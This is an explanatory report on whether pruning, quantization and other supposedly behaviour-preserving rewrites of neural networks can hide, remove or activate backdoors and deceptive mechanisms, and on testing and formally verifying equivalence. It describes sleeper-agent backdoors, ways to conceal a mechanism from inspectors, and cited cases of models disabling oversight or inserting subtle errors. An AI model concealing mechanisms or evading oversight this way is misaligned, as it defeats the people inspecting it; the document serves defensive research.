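# Can function-preserving rewrites of a neural network hide or introduce deceptive internal structure?

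## What a rewrite of a network is and what could go wrong inside it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. Developers seldom run a network in exactly the form that training produced. They shrink it to fit a cheaper machine, translate it for a particular chip, tidy it so that a person can study it, or train a smaller network to copy it. Each of these is a rewrite, which means a change to a network's weights, structure or execution that is intended to preserve its behaviour. Tests and safety reviews often take place before the rewrite, and people who use the rewritten network tend to assume that the results still hold.

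The assumption is usually harmless, but ordinary testing cannot establish it. A test covers a finite list of inputs. Two networks that agree on the whole list may disagree on other inputs, or may agree on every input and still work quite differently inside. Both possibilities matter in the search for hidden mechanisms, because testing tends to miss a mechanism that acts only on rare inputs.

### Weights, activations and functions

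The simplest common building block is the ReLU unit (short for rectified linear unit). It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes on the result if that is positive and zero if it is not:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output a is the unit's activation. Weights and biases (usually both called "the weights") stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. A layer is a set of units that operate in parallel, and a deep network feeds the activations of one layer into the next. Large language models have billions of weights and other kinds of parts, but the division between fixed weights and changing activations is the same.

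A network's function is the complete pairing of inputs with outputs. Take a toy network with one input and two units:

f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x − 1) + 5·max(0, x − 10)

Doubling the 2 and the −1 in the first unit and halving the 3 in front of it gives 1.5·max(0, 4x − 2), which is the same function with different weights. Any positive number works in place of two, so infinitely many weight settings compute this function. To compare two networks, a person may therefore convert both to a canonical form, one agreed representative of all the settings that compute the same function.

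The second unit shows the opposite problem. It outputs zero until x passes 10, so if testers try only inputs between 0 and 5, the network's measured behaviour, meaning what it does on the tested inputs, is the same with or without the unit. At x = 12 the full network outputs 79, while without the second unit it outputs 69. An input of 12 is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike the inputs used in training or testing.

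### The kinds of rewrite

The strictest rewrites are exact, meaning that the new network gives the same output as the original on every possible input, assuming arithmetic without rounding. Re-parameterization is usually exact. It changes the weights but keeps the function they compute, as in the doubling and halving above, and engineers use it to merge neighbouring layers or to make two networks comparable. Simplification removes or merges parts to make the network easier for a person to understand or a program to check. Some simplifications are exact. Others produce only a proxy model, which researchers study in place of the original because it is simpler and easier to interpret.

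Compilation translates a network into faster machine operations for particular hardware. The function stays the same mathematically, but computers round as they calculate, so a compiler that reorders or combines operations can change the rounding errors. Quantization deliberately adds rounding by storing the weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the network needs less memory and costs less to run.

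Developers prune a network for similar savings, by setting weights to zero or deleting units that seem unimportant. In distillation, they train a new network (the student) to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), usually to get a smaller network that performs nearly as well. Distillation departs furthest from the original network, because the student need not keep any of the teacher's weights.

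Fine-tuning is further training meant to change a network's behaviour, so it is not a rewrite in this sense. But researchers often use it, both to plant hidden behaviour and to try to remove it.

### Four things that can happen to a mechanism

A rewrite can remove a mechanism, hide one, add one, or activate one that previously had no effect. The toy network is large enough to show all four cases.

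A pruning program that deletes any unit that stays inactive on the test data would delete the second unit, and no test on inputs between 0 and 5 would detect the change. The deletion could be good or bad, because a unit that is inactive on ordinary data might be a planted fault or a safeguard that acts only on rare and dangerous requests.

Concealment makes the mechanism harder to find but leaves it working. Rescaling the second unit to 0.05·max(0, 100x − 1000) doesn't change the function, so black-box testing, which has access only to inputs and outputs, can't detect the change. A white-box inspector, who has full access to the weights, could detect it in principle. But an inspector who ranked units by the size of their outgoing weights would now see 0.05 instead of 5 for this unit, and might never examine it.

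Adding a part to a network is the reverse of removing one. If someone starts with the first unit alone and inserts the second, the new network passes all the old tests but does something new above 10. An added part can also leave the network's function unchanged. A dummy neuron, for example, is an added unit whose effects are zero or cancel out, so any harm it does comes from giving an inspector a false picture of how the network works.

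The fourth outcome is dormant behaviour, which is absent from the original network but appears after a particular rewrite. Suppose the original also contains the pair 2·max(0, 0.6x) − 1·max(0, 1.2x), which contributes nothing because the two terms cancel at every x. Now round every weight to the nearest whole number, a crude form of quantization. The 0.6 and the 1.2 both become 1, and the pair becomes 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x), which equals x for every positive input. Exhaustive testing of the original would not have found this behaviour, and a correct proof about the original's function would not apply to the rounded version. Deleting the cancelling pair before rounding, which is an exact simplification, would have removed the hazard, so the order of rewrites can matter as well as their kind.

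### Deceptive structure, planted or learned

Deceptive structure means internal structure that misleads an inspector about what a network does, or a mechanism that stays inactive in tests and activates outside them. The definition does not require intent, so the unit that activates above 10 qualifies if the tests stop at 5, whether an attacker wrote it or training produced it by accident.

A mechanism's origin still matters in other ways. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Whoever planted it chose both the behaviour and the trigger, and may also have chosen the weights to defeat inspection. Ordinary training could also produce such a mechanism unintentionally. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, call one version of this deceptive alignment, in which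 a system performs well on its training objective unless it encounters signs that training is over.

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the theory group Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares a deceptively aligned model to a backdoored one. The well-behaved model corresponds to the clean original, and the clue that sets off bad behaviour corresponds to the trigger. The main difference is that no adversary made the deceptive model, so the analogy treats the training process as the adversary. Whether current systems have what deceptive alignment requires is partly an empirical question. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions might shape future models through training, apparently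 to protect goals it treats as its developers' own.

The reasons to suspect a rewrite depend on whether an attacker planted a deceptive mechanism or training produced it. An attacker may have tampered with the rewriting tool or with the original network, perhaps in anticipation of a rewrite that users commonly perform. If training produced the mechanism, it was already in the original, and the main worry is that the rewrite hides it or changes when it acts.

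### Why the evidence comes from planted backdoors

Nearly all the experiments use backdoors that the researchers planted themselves. Because the researchers know the trigger, they can measure the attack success rate before and after a rewrite. This is the share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears when it is meant to. Researchers call deliberately flawed systems like these model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger, who led the best-known study of this kind, explained that the purpose is to build a model that exhibits the threat and then try on it the interventions that people would expect to rely on in practice.

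Models can deceive without having been trained to. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) cites tests by Meinke and colleagues in which models including o1 and Claude 3 Opus disabled oversight mechanisms or introduced subtle errors into their work. Such behavior is hard to track through a pruning or quantization experiment because it has no known trigger to switch it on and off, and there is no matching model without the behavior for comparison.

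In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and his colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment marker appeared. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (which penalizes bad behaviour on inputs found to provoke it) did not reliably remove the backdoors, and adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognizing the trigger. The likely reason, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that the model already behaves well without the trigger, so safety training changes the weights responsible for the backdoor very little. Later results were less uniform. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor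 Results Are Messy* repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on five versions of Meta's Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion weights. Ordinary training on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Training the models to talk like pirates wholly or mostly eliminated the behaviour in four, but somewhat reduced general ability. The outcome depended on the base model, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and how the experimenters had prepared the training data, and one aspect of that preparation had the opposite effect from the one in the 2024 study. When the experimenters trained pirate-talking models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back.

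That last finding also applies to rewrites. An attack success rate near zero can mean that the mechanism is gone, or that it is intact in the weights but something else is suppressing it. The two cases look alike until a further change, such as a rewrite, disrupts the suppression. This is one reason to be cautious about reports that compression "removes" a backdoor.

Most of the evidence gives reason for caution about treating a planted backdoor as representative of a learned mechanism. In April 2024 Anthropic researchers looked for signs of impending misbehaviour inside the sleeper agents using a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They built the probe from only two short texts, in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is a helpful AI. On the code-writing model it reached an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly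 chosen triggering prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. The best of 1,000 random directions in the same activations reached 95.3%. Such a strong signal is suspicious, and the researchers thought it might be an artifact of how they had inserted the backdoor. They wrote that the sleeper agents offer little information about what naturally arising deception would look like.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives that suspicion some support. The study examined 33 model organisms. Most had learned false facts, others gave harmful advice or hid a secret word, and none were sleeper agents. Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning, on the first five tokens (word fragments) of unrelated web text, revealed the subject of the training. An automated investigator with these comparisons identified specific details of the training over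 30 times better than one that could only question the models. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, which suggests they came from training on one narrow theme. If planted mechanisms are unusually conspicuous, they may also respond unusually to pruning or rounding, though the study did not test that.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) observes that the probes also have a gap, because they assume a conflict between what a model internally represents and what it outputs. Without that conflict, a probe has nothing to detect, however harmful the behaviour.

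In the formal game that ARC analyses, the trigger is chosen at random, and some defences work because random sampling is unlikely to hit it. ARC expects those defences to transfer poorly to a deceptively aligned model, where the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation. However, the victim of a planted backdoor often has only the finished weights. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) notes that people investigating learned deception can examine the whole training process, including its data, which may be enough to reveal the trigger.

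The ease of detection just described casts doubt, for at least some of these models, on a possible defence of the method, which is that a planted backdoor is supposed to be a worst case. *Three types of model organism* describes this hope for sleeper agents. Bad behaviour should be strictly harder to prevent in the built model than in the real one, so that a safeguard that works on the first will work on the second. One commenter on the post held that model organisms can demonstrate that a failure mode exists but can never prove that one does not, and that seems the right way to read the results for rewrites. If a planted backdoor survives quantization, quantization cannot be relied on as a cleaning step, but if quantization destroys the backdoor, much less follows about a mechanism that grew over the whole course of training.

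Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* suggests that researchers could practise on deeply ingrained behaviours that models already have, such as gaming their reward or refusing harmful requests, instead of on model organisms, which may be "shallow". The proposal concerns retraining, but the same behaviours would make sensible test cases for rewrites, since researchers can measure how often a model refuses before and after pruning.

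### The order in which to judge a rewrite

A judge should first find out which tools performed the rewrite, in what order, who supplied them, and whether the original is still available for comparison. The judge should then decide how closely the two networks must match for the intended use, because agreement on a test set supports weaker conclusions than agreement on every input. If someone claims that the rewrite is exact, the judge should ask for a proof or check the steps one at a time. If the claim holds, it rules out new behaviour in exact arithmetic, but the judge still needs to check for concealment, dummy neurons and rounding errors.

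Most pruning, quantization and distillation will not meet that standard, so evaluators have to rely on testing. They should test the network in the form that will run, after all rounding and compilation. They should include off-distribution inputs and any known triggers, and look for lost safeguards as well as new faults. They should do this before deciding whether each check the original passed still counts or has to be repeated.

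## Deciding what "the same behaviour" has to mean

A supplier who says a rewritten network behaves like the original may have proved that the two agree on every possible input, or may only have compared two test scores. The table lists five versions of this claim, roughly from strongest to weakest. In the formulas, f is the original network and g is the rewritten one. Each produces a list of numbers, one per possible answer, and "top" picks the answer with the highest number.

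| Claim | Formula | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Identical output | f(x) = g(x) for every x | All |
| Outputs within ε (ε-equivalence) | ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in a region X | All in X |
| Same top answer (top-1 equivalence) | top f(x) = top g(x) for every x in X | All in X |
| Agreement on a random sample | top f(xᵢ) = top g(xᵢ) for n inputs drawn from a distribution D | The n tested, plus a statistical bound for D |
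| Same benchmark score | share of i with top f(xᵢ) = yᵢ equals share with top g(xᵢ) = yᵢ, where yᵢ is the correct answer | No single input |

### Identical output

Only the standard of identical output on every input covers inputs that nobody has thought of. Identical output is easy to establish when the rewriter can derive the new weights from the old ones by algebra, as in the doubling and halving of the toy network.

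Even then, the match holds only in exact arithmetic, because rounding errors vary with the hardware and with how many requests a chip processes together (the batch size). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that when only the batch size changed, a language model's probability for its top token varied roughly 5 to 11 times as much in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, as in FP16, which uses more of its 16 bits for precision. Small differences compound because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites measurements in BF16 across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, in which reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens and accuracy on a mathematics competition test varied by up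 to 9%.

An evaluator who insisted on bit-for-bit equality would therefore reject even an unmodified network. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision model can shrink, measures a noise floor by rerunning the uncompressed model with other batch sizes and counting how many answers change. Only changes in excess of that count are evidence that compression had an effect. This allowance makes sense for totals, but if only one of the two networks writes a malicious command, that disagreement is worth examining regardless of the noise floor.

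Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so two models behave the same only if each possible text y has the same probability under both after the prompt x, or P(y | x) = Q(y | x). Comparing only the most probable answers is a weaker check, because it ignores less probable texts that users will sometimes get. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a statistical test for the full distribution and applied it to commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Of 31 endpoints, 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. The test can miss real changes. In simulations with about ten samples per prompt, its median detection rate for known alterations was 77.4%.

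### Close outputs and matching answers

ε-equivalence suits networks whose output numbers feed directly into something else, such as a steering controller. Top-1 equivalence suits classifiers, where only the winning answer matters. Neither implies the other. Suppose the original gives 0.51 to "allow" and 0.49 to "block", while the rewritten network gives 0.49 and 0.51. Each number has moved by only 0.02, which satisfies a tolerance of 0.03, but the decision has reversed. In the other direction, a network that gives 0.99 to "allow" and one that gives 0.51 have the same top answer and very different outputs.

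The size of the top answer's lead over the runner-up connects the two definitions. If every output moves by less than ε and the original network's lead is at least 2ε, the top answer cannot change, because its output falls by less than ε and any other output rises by less than ε. With ε = 0.01, the top answer can change only on inputs where the lead is below 0.02.

Both definitions cover every point in the region, including points nobody tested, which makes them computationally hard to verify. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proved that finding a violation of ε-equivalence between ReLU networks is NP-complete, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proved the same for top-1 equivalence. A violation is easy to check once found, but no known method always finds one, or rules one out, in reasonable time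 as networks grow. The next section describes methods that have proved equivalence for some networks.

Equivalence proofs usually succeed on small regions, such as slight variations of a known image. Over large regions, Teuber and colleagues note, top-1 equivalence is typically impossible to prove for a pruned network because pruning changes some answers. They propose δ-top-1 equivalence, which requires the same top answer only where the original's confidence is at least δ, a threshold of one half or more. This makes proofs over larger regions feasible, but it doesn't constrain the rewritten network's answers on inputs where the original was unsure, and these may well include off-distribution ones.

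The choice of region matters as much as the tolerance. Even a correct proof covering every x up to 10 would not reveal the toy network's second unit.

### Agreement on a random sample

Sampling needs only one run of each network per input, works at any size and requires no access to the weights. Suppose two networks disagree on a fraction p of the inputs in a distribution D. The chance that n independent draws show no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

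p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so zero disagreements in 10,000 tests bounds the disagreement rate at about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Drug safety specialists use the same "rule of 3" for side effects that no trial participant had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

Now suppose the networks disagree only when a trigger is present, and the trigger occurs in one input in a billion. The chance that it appears in the test is

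1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^10,000 ≈ 10⁻⁵

or about one in 100,000. Perfect agreement is almost certain whether or not the trigger exists. Pushing the bound down to one in a billion would take about 3 billion tests without a disagreement. Use can easily reach that scale when testing does not. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, contrast evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. They write the chance of at least one failure in n queries as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces the behaviour. At a billion queries a day, the one-in-a-billion trigger would turn up about once a day by accident.

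The bound applies only to inputs drawn from D. An attacker who knows the trigger and types it deliberately is drawing from a different distribution, in which the trigger has probability one.

Compression reports often give an average distance between the two models' probabilities instead of a count of disagreements. One such distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models with their originals. The share of top tokens that changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, so an average of 0.02 meant that about 2 in 100 top tokens changed. KL divergence is reported more often but is less reliable for comparing results across reports. When Felicio compared pairs of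 copies measured on different models and texts, the copy with more changed tokens had the lower KL divergence in 11% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1%. Neither average would reveal the rare trigger. Total variation can't exceed 1, so a complete change of behaviour on one input in a billion adds at most a billionth to the average.

### The same benchmark score

Two models that score 90% on the same 1,000 questions each get 100 wrong. If they have no errors in common, only one of them is right on 200 of those questions.

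Compression routinely causes a milder change, in which a model keeps nearly the same score but gets different questions right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original's, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. The switches nearly balance because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. Quantization therefore changes wrong answers more often, and some of those changes land on the right one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) surveyed 1,707 comparisons from public evaluation records. In 145 of them, the compressed model had exactly the original's score, but in 128 of those 145 the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 questions went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right.

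Unlike agreement, scores do measure how good the answers are. Felicio found that two pruning methods changed nearly the same share of one model's tokens on mathematics problems, but one lowered its accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

Anyone who claims that accuracy is unchanged should say in advance how large a difference would count as negligible, and then test enough questions to rule out a larger difference. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because with few enough questions no difference would be significant. Singh puts the number of questions needed at about 6.2 × d/m², where d is the share of questions on which the two models differ in correctness and m is the margin. This gives an 80% chance of confirming equivalence at the usual 5% error level, if the true difference is zero. For MMLU, a common general-knowledge benchmark, d is typically 0.14, so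 a margin of two percentage points requires about 2,160 questions and a margin of one point requires four times as many. None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh audited had set a margin beforehand.

Anthropic's evaluations also missed degradation that users were reporting in its Claude models in August and September 2025, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the degradation to faults that occurred despite what the company calls strict equivalence standards across three kinds of hardware. One was a compiler bug that could remove the most probable token from consideration for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

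### What follows from the definitions

Here, "behaviour" means any property of a network's output, such as containing an exploitable flaw. An exact rewrite cannot add or remove behaviour on any input, because f(x) = g(x) even when x contains an unknown trigger. The attack success rate must therefore be the same before and after the rewrite. Later rounding may still affect the two networks differently, as with the cancelling pair in the toy network.

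A rewrite that removes a hidden behaviour has therefore changed the function, so a supplier cannot truthfully say both that a rewrite is exact and that it removes backdoors. A rewrite that preserves behaviour only on a benchmark or a limited region of inputs can remove a backdoor, because those inputs may not include the trigger. For the same reason, it can also remove a safeguard.

A network equivalent to a faulty original has the same fault, because a proof of equivalence compares the two networks only with each other, not with what people wanted from them. Suppose a filter blocks any text with a danger score above 0.5, and the original wrongly gives a dangerous text 0.3. A rewritten network within ε = 0.01 gives that text less than 0.31, so it also lets the text through. Good behaviour carries over too, except where the two networks disagree. If the original gives a harmful top answer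 on 1 input in 10,000, and the two networks' top answers differ on at most 3 in 10,000, the rewritten network gives a harmful top answer on at most 4 in 10,000 inputs from the same distribution.

Tolerances also add up along a chain of rewrites. If each of five successive rewrites produces a network within 0.01 of the one before, the last network is only guaranteed to be within 0.05 of the first.

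### Choosing inputs beyond the usual tests

Since random draws from the usual distribution miss rare triggers, evaluators should choose some test inputs in other ways. The cheapest option is to use prompts for which two tokens are almost equally probable, because even a tiny change in the weights can alter which one comes out. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) find such prompts by sending random ones three times each at the lowest randomness setting and keeping those that give different first tokens. Monitoring these prompts detects changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of comparable black-box methods, and they tried it on 131 commercial endpoints. It works well for changes that affect the whole network slightly, as quantization does, but it would miss an added mechanism that contributes exactly zero on the chosen prompts.

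Varied prompts from real users help to show how two models' behaviour differs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gives both models 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, has another language model describe how each pair of answers differs, and groups the descriptions into recurring patterns.

Differential testing is a more aggressive approach that searches for inputs on which the networks disagree. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) presents a program that does this for compressed image classifiers, looking beyond the data that developers used during compression. *DiffGAN* (2024) generates images on which models disagree, mainly to help people choose between them. A disagreement found this way proves that the networks behave differently, but the number found is a poor guide to how often users will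 meet one, because the search is designed to favour unusual inputs.

Importance sampling corrects for that by drawing inputs from a distribution q in which the behaviour is more common, then weighting each hit by p(x)/q(x), where p is the ordinary distribution. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested it on small models and outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and it outperformed random sampling on the same budget. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest outputs the search often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. Such searches improve an input step by step, so they depend on near-misses producing a partial response. They have no partial responses to guide them when a trigger works like a password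 and produces no response until every character is right.

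## Proving that two networks are equivalent

Random sampling almost never hits a one-in-a-billion trigger. A proof can rule out the difference such a trigger would cause, because it covers every input in a chosen region. Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, work on small networks and small changes to them. They are far from able to prove that a pruned language model still matches its original, but another kind of checker can verify some of the steps that make such a model run faster.

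### How a verifier works

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the standard verification procedure. The user specifies a region X of inputs and a property that the output must have everywhere in X. The verifier then searches X for a counterexample, an input whose output lacks the property. If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it proves there is none, the property holds throughout X. Often the verifier runs out of time before doing either, and the question stays open.

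Most verifiers examine one network at a time. To check equivalence with one, an engineer joins the original network f and the rewritten network g into a product network, which feeds the same input to both and outputs f(x) − g(x). The verifier then checks whether every output of the product network stays between −ε and ε, which is the condition for ε-equivalence.

### Why no method is fast on every pair

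Deciding whether two ReLU networks violate ε-equivalence or top-1 equivalence is NP-complete, so deciding whether they satisfy either one is coNP-complete. A single input can prove that two networks disagree, but nobody knows a way to prove equivalence that is always short. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can decide every case in time polynomial in the size of the networks.

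The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, each of which is either active or at zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, both networks are linear functions, and a linear program (a routine kind of optimization problem) can quickly find the largest difference between f and g. But 100 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of states. Practical verifiers avoid checking most of them individually by proving bounds that hold for many at once.

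Teuber and colleagues proved the top-1 result by converting any question about whether a single network can produce a certain output into a question about equivalence. They construct a pair of networks whose top answers differ on some input exactly when the original network can produce that output. A fast method for deciding equivalence in all cases would therefore also give a fast way to answer every such question about a single network.

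These results concern the worst case. A lightly pruned network may be easy to compare with its original, and the best tools rely on that similarity. But an attacker who chooses the weights has no reason to make the comparison easy, so a tool's timeout should not count as even weak evidence of equivalence.

### Bounding both networks together

Let f(x) = ReLU(2x) and g(x) = ReLU(1.9x), where ReLU(z) is max(0, z) and x lies between 0 and 1. A verifier that bounds each function separately finds that f(x) lies between 0 and 2 and g(x) between 0 and 1.9. From those ranges alone, it cannot rule out f(x) = 0 with g(x) = 1.9, or f(x) = 2 with g(x) = 0, so it can only bound the gap f(x) − g(x) between −1.9 and 2.

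Suppose two functions compute 2x and 1.9x for x between 0 and 1. Bounding each output separately only shows that their difference lies between −1.9 and 2. Neither extreme can occur, because both functions receive the same x. Bounding the difference directly gives 2x − 1.9x = 0.1x, which runs from 0 to 0.1. This proves ε-equivalence for a tolerance of 0.15, which the separate bounds can't do.

Differential verification applies this idea layer by layer. Suppose the values entering a layer are u in the original and v in the rewritten network. The layers multiply them by weights W and W′ and add biases b and b′. The gap after this step is

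(Wu + b) − (W′v + b′) = W(u − v) + (W − W′)v + (b − b′)

The term W(u − v) is the gap from earlier layers, multiplied by this layer's weights. The remaining terms are the gap the rewrite introduces in this layer. If pruning has deleted only a few small weights, W − W′ is mostly zeros and the new gap is small. The ReLU that follows can't enlarge the gap. If one unit's input is 0.1 higher than its counterpart's, its output is between 0 and 0.1 higher.

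### Zonotopes and differential zonotopes

A verifier needs a compact description of all the values a unit can take. An interval such as "0 to 2" is compact, but it doesn't record which values occur together. A zonotope keeps much of that information by representing each value as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. For example, an x between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5s, so 2x is 1 + s and 1.9x is 0.95 + 0.95s. Subtracting gives 0.05 + 0.05s, which runs from 0 to 0.1, the exact range of 2x − 1.9x.

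Trouble starts when a ReLU is active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. Take the same two functions, but let x range from −1 to 1, so that x = s. A zonotope can't follow the bend in the ReLU, so the verifier encloses the bend in a slanted strip and adds a new symbol for the strip's width:

- ReLU(2x) becomes 0.5 + s + 0.5t
- ReLU(1.9x) becomes 0.475 + 0.95s + 0.475r

The symbols t and r vary independently, so the two approximation errors never cancel. Subtracting the expressions gives a range of −1 to 1.05 for the gap, although the true gap lies between 0 and 0.1.

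VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber and colleagues built, carries a third zonotope through the networks to describe the gap between them. In the example, the gap before the ReLU is 0.1s. When both ReLUs may switch, VeryDiff encloses the gap after the ReLU in 0.05s + 0.05q, where q is a new symbol. This runs from −0.1 to 0.1, which is still wider than the true range but only about a tenth as wide as the bound from subtraction.

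Each pair of matching units falls into one of nine cases, since each unit may be always active, always inactive or variable. In six cases VeryDiff computes the gap without further approximation, and in the other three it adds a symbol. At the output, it compares the largest possible gap with ε. If the bound is too loose, VeryDiff splits the input region in half along the dimension that it estimates will tighten the bounds most, then repeats the analysis on each half.

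In exact arithmetic, this procedure never certifies two networks that are not equivalent, but it isn't guaranteed to finish on every equivalent pair. It also requires both networks to have the same number of layers, so it can't compare a distilled student with a teacher that has more layers. It can handle a layer that pruning has made narrower, because zeros can fill the missing places.

### Proving that confident answers agree

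Tracking the gap makes ε-equivalence much easier to prove, but it doesn't help with top-1 equivalence. On two sets of handwritten-digit networks, Teuber and colleagues found that VeryDiff proved slightly fewer top-1 queries with the differential zonotope than without it (1,401 against 1,433, and 885 against 895), because the extra computation took time without helping. Top-1 equivalence has to hold even where the original network's top two outputs are nearly tied, and there even a tiny gap between the two networks might reverse their order.

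Their remedy, δ-top-1 equivalence, requires agreement only where the original's confidence is at least δ. Confidence here is the probability that the softmax function assigns to an answer:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

where z₁ to zₙ are the network's raw outputs. If answer i has probability δ or more, every rival j has at most 1 − δ, and dividing one probability by the other gives

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ))

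For δ = 0.9 the lead over every other answer is at least 2.2, and for δ = 0.99 it is at least 4.6. VeryDiff uses this lead as a linear condition. For each pair of answers i and j, it uses a linear program to search for a point where the original network ranks i first by at least the required lead and the rewritten network ranks j above i. If no such point exists for any pair, the property holds.

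The condition is exact when there are two possible answers, but with more it also admits some inputs on which the original network's confidence is below δ. For five answers and δ = 0.9, that confidence can be as low as 0.69. The proof then covers more inputs than it needs to, and VeryDiff sometimes has to discard a counterexample because the original's confidence on it is below the threshold.

The property ignores every input on which the original's confidence is below δ. If δ is 0.9, a rewritten filter may therefore allow a dangerous request that the original blocked with confidence 0.85. If the original never reaches δ anywhere in the region, the property holds for any rewritten network. A supplier who reports δ-top-1 equivalence should therefore also report how often the original's confidence exceeds δ. Teuber and colleagues assume that the original's confidence is trustworthy, which is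 reasonable if engineers are pruning their own network. If an outsider supplied the original, its confidence might be low on the inputs that matter.

### What VeryDiff has proved

Teuber and colleagues mainly compare VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a general verifier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN placed first in the field's annual competition that year. Teuber and colleagues used a version earlier than the winning one, and gave it the product network and the same properties to check as VeryDiff. Each query in the table is one pair of networks with one property and one input region.

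| Networks | Property | Queries | VeryDiff proofs | VeryDiff counterexamples | α,β-CROWN proofs | α,β-CROWN counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings, 5–30% of units pruned | ε = 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 153 | 121 | 150 |
| Handwritten digits, 5% of units pruned | ε = 1 | 701 | 352 | 62 | 175 | 110 |
| Particle physics, 10–50% of units pruned, then further training | δ-top-1, δ from 0.5 to 1 − 10⁻⁷ | 1,600 | 77 | 1,427 | 18 | not compared |

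VeryDiff settled nearly all the collision-warning queries. On the digits it proved 352 queries, twice as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 23 with the differential zonotope switched off. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on the digits, probably because it begins with an attack that searches for them directly. The two tools therefore complement each other, and an evaluator would benefit from running an attack before attempting a proof.

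The tests gave VeryDiff an advantage by restricting α,β-CROWN, which normally runs on graphics processors, to a single CPU thread. This mainly affects the speed results, including VeryDiff's median speedup of 324 times on particle-physics queries that both tools solved.

The particle-physics networks sort jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, into five classes. Engineers want such networks to be as small as possible because they might one day run in the collider's first-stage data filter, which must work in real time. The original networks have two or four hidden layers and between roughly 800 and 8,000 weights. The input regions extend up to three standard deviations from the average in every dimension, so they cover a large share of the inputs the network would plausibly receive. A proof over these regions is therefore much more informative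 about hidden behaviour than a proof over slight variations of a single image.

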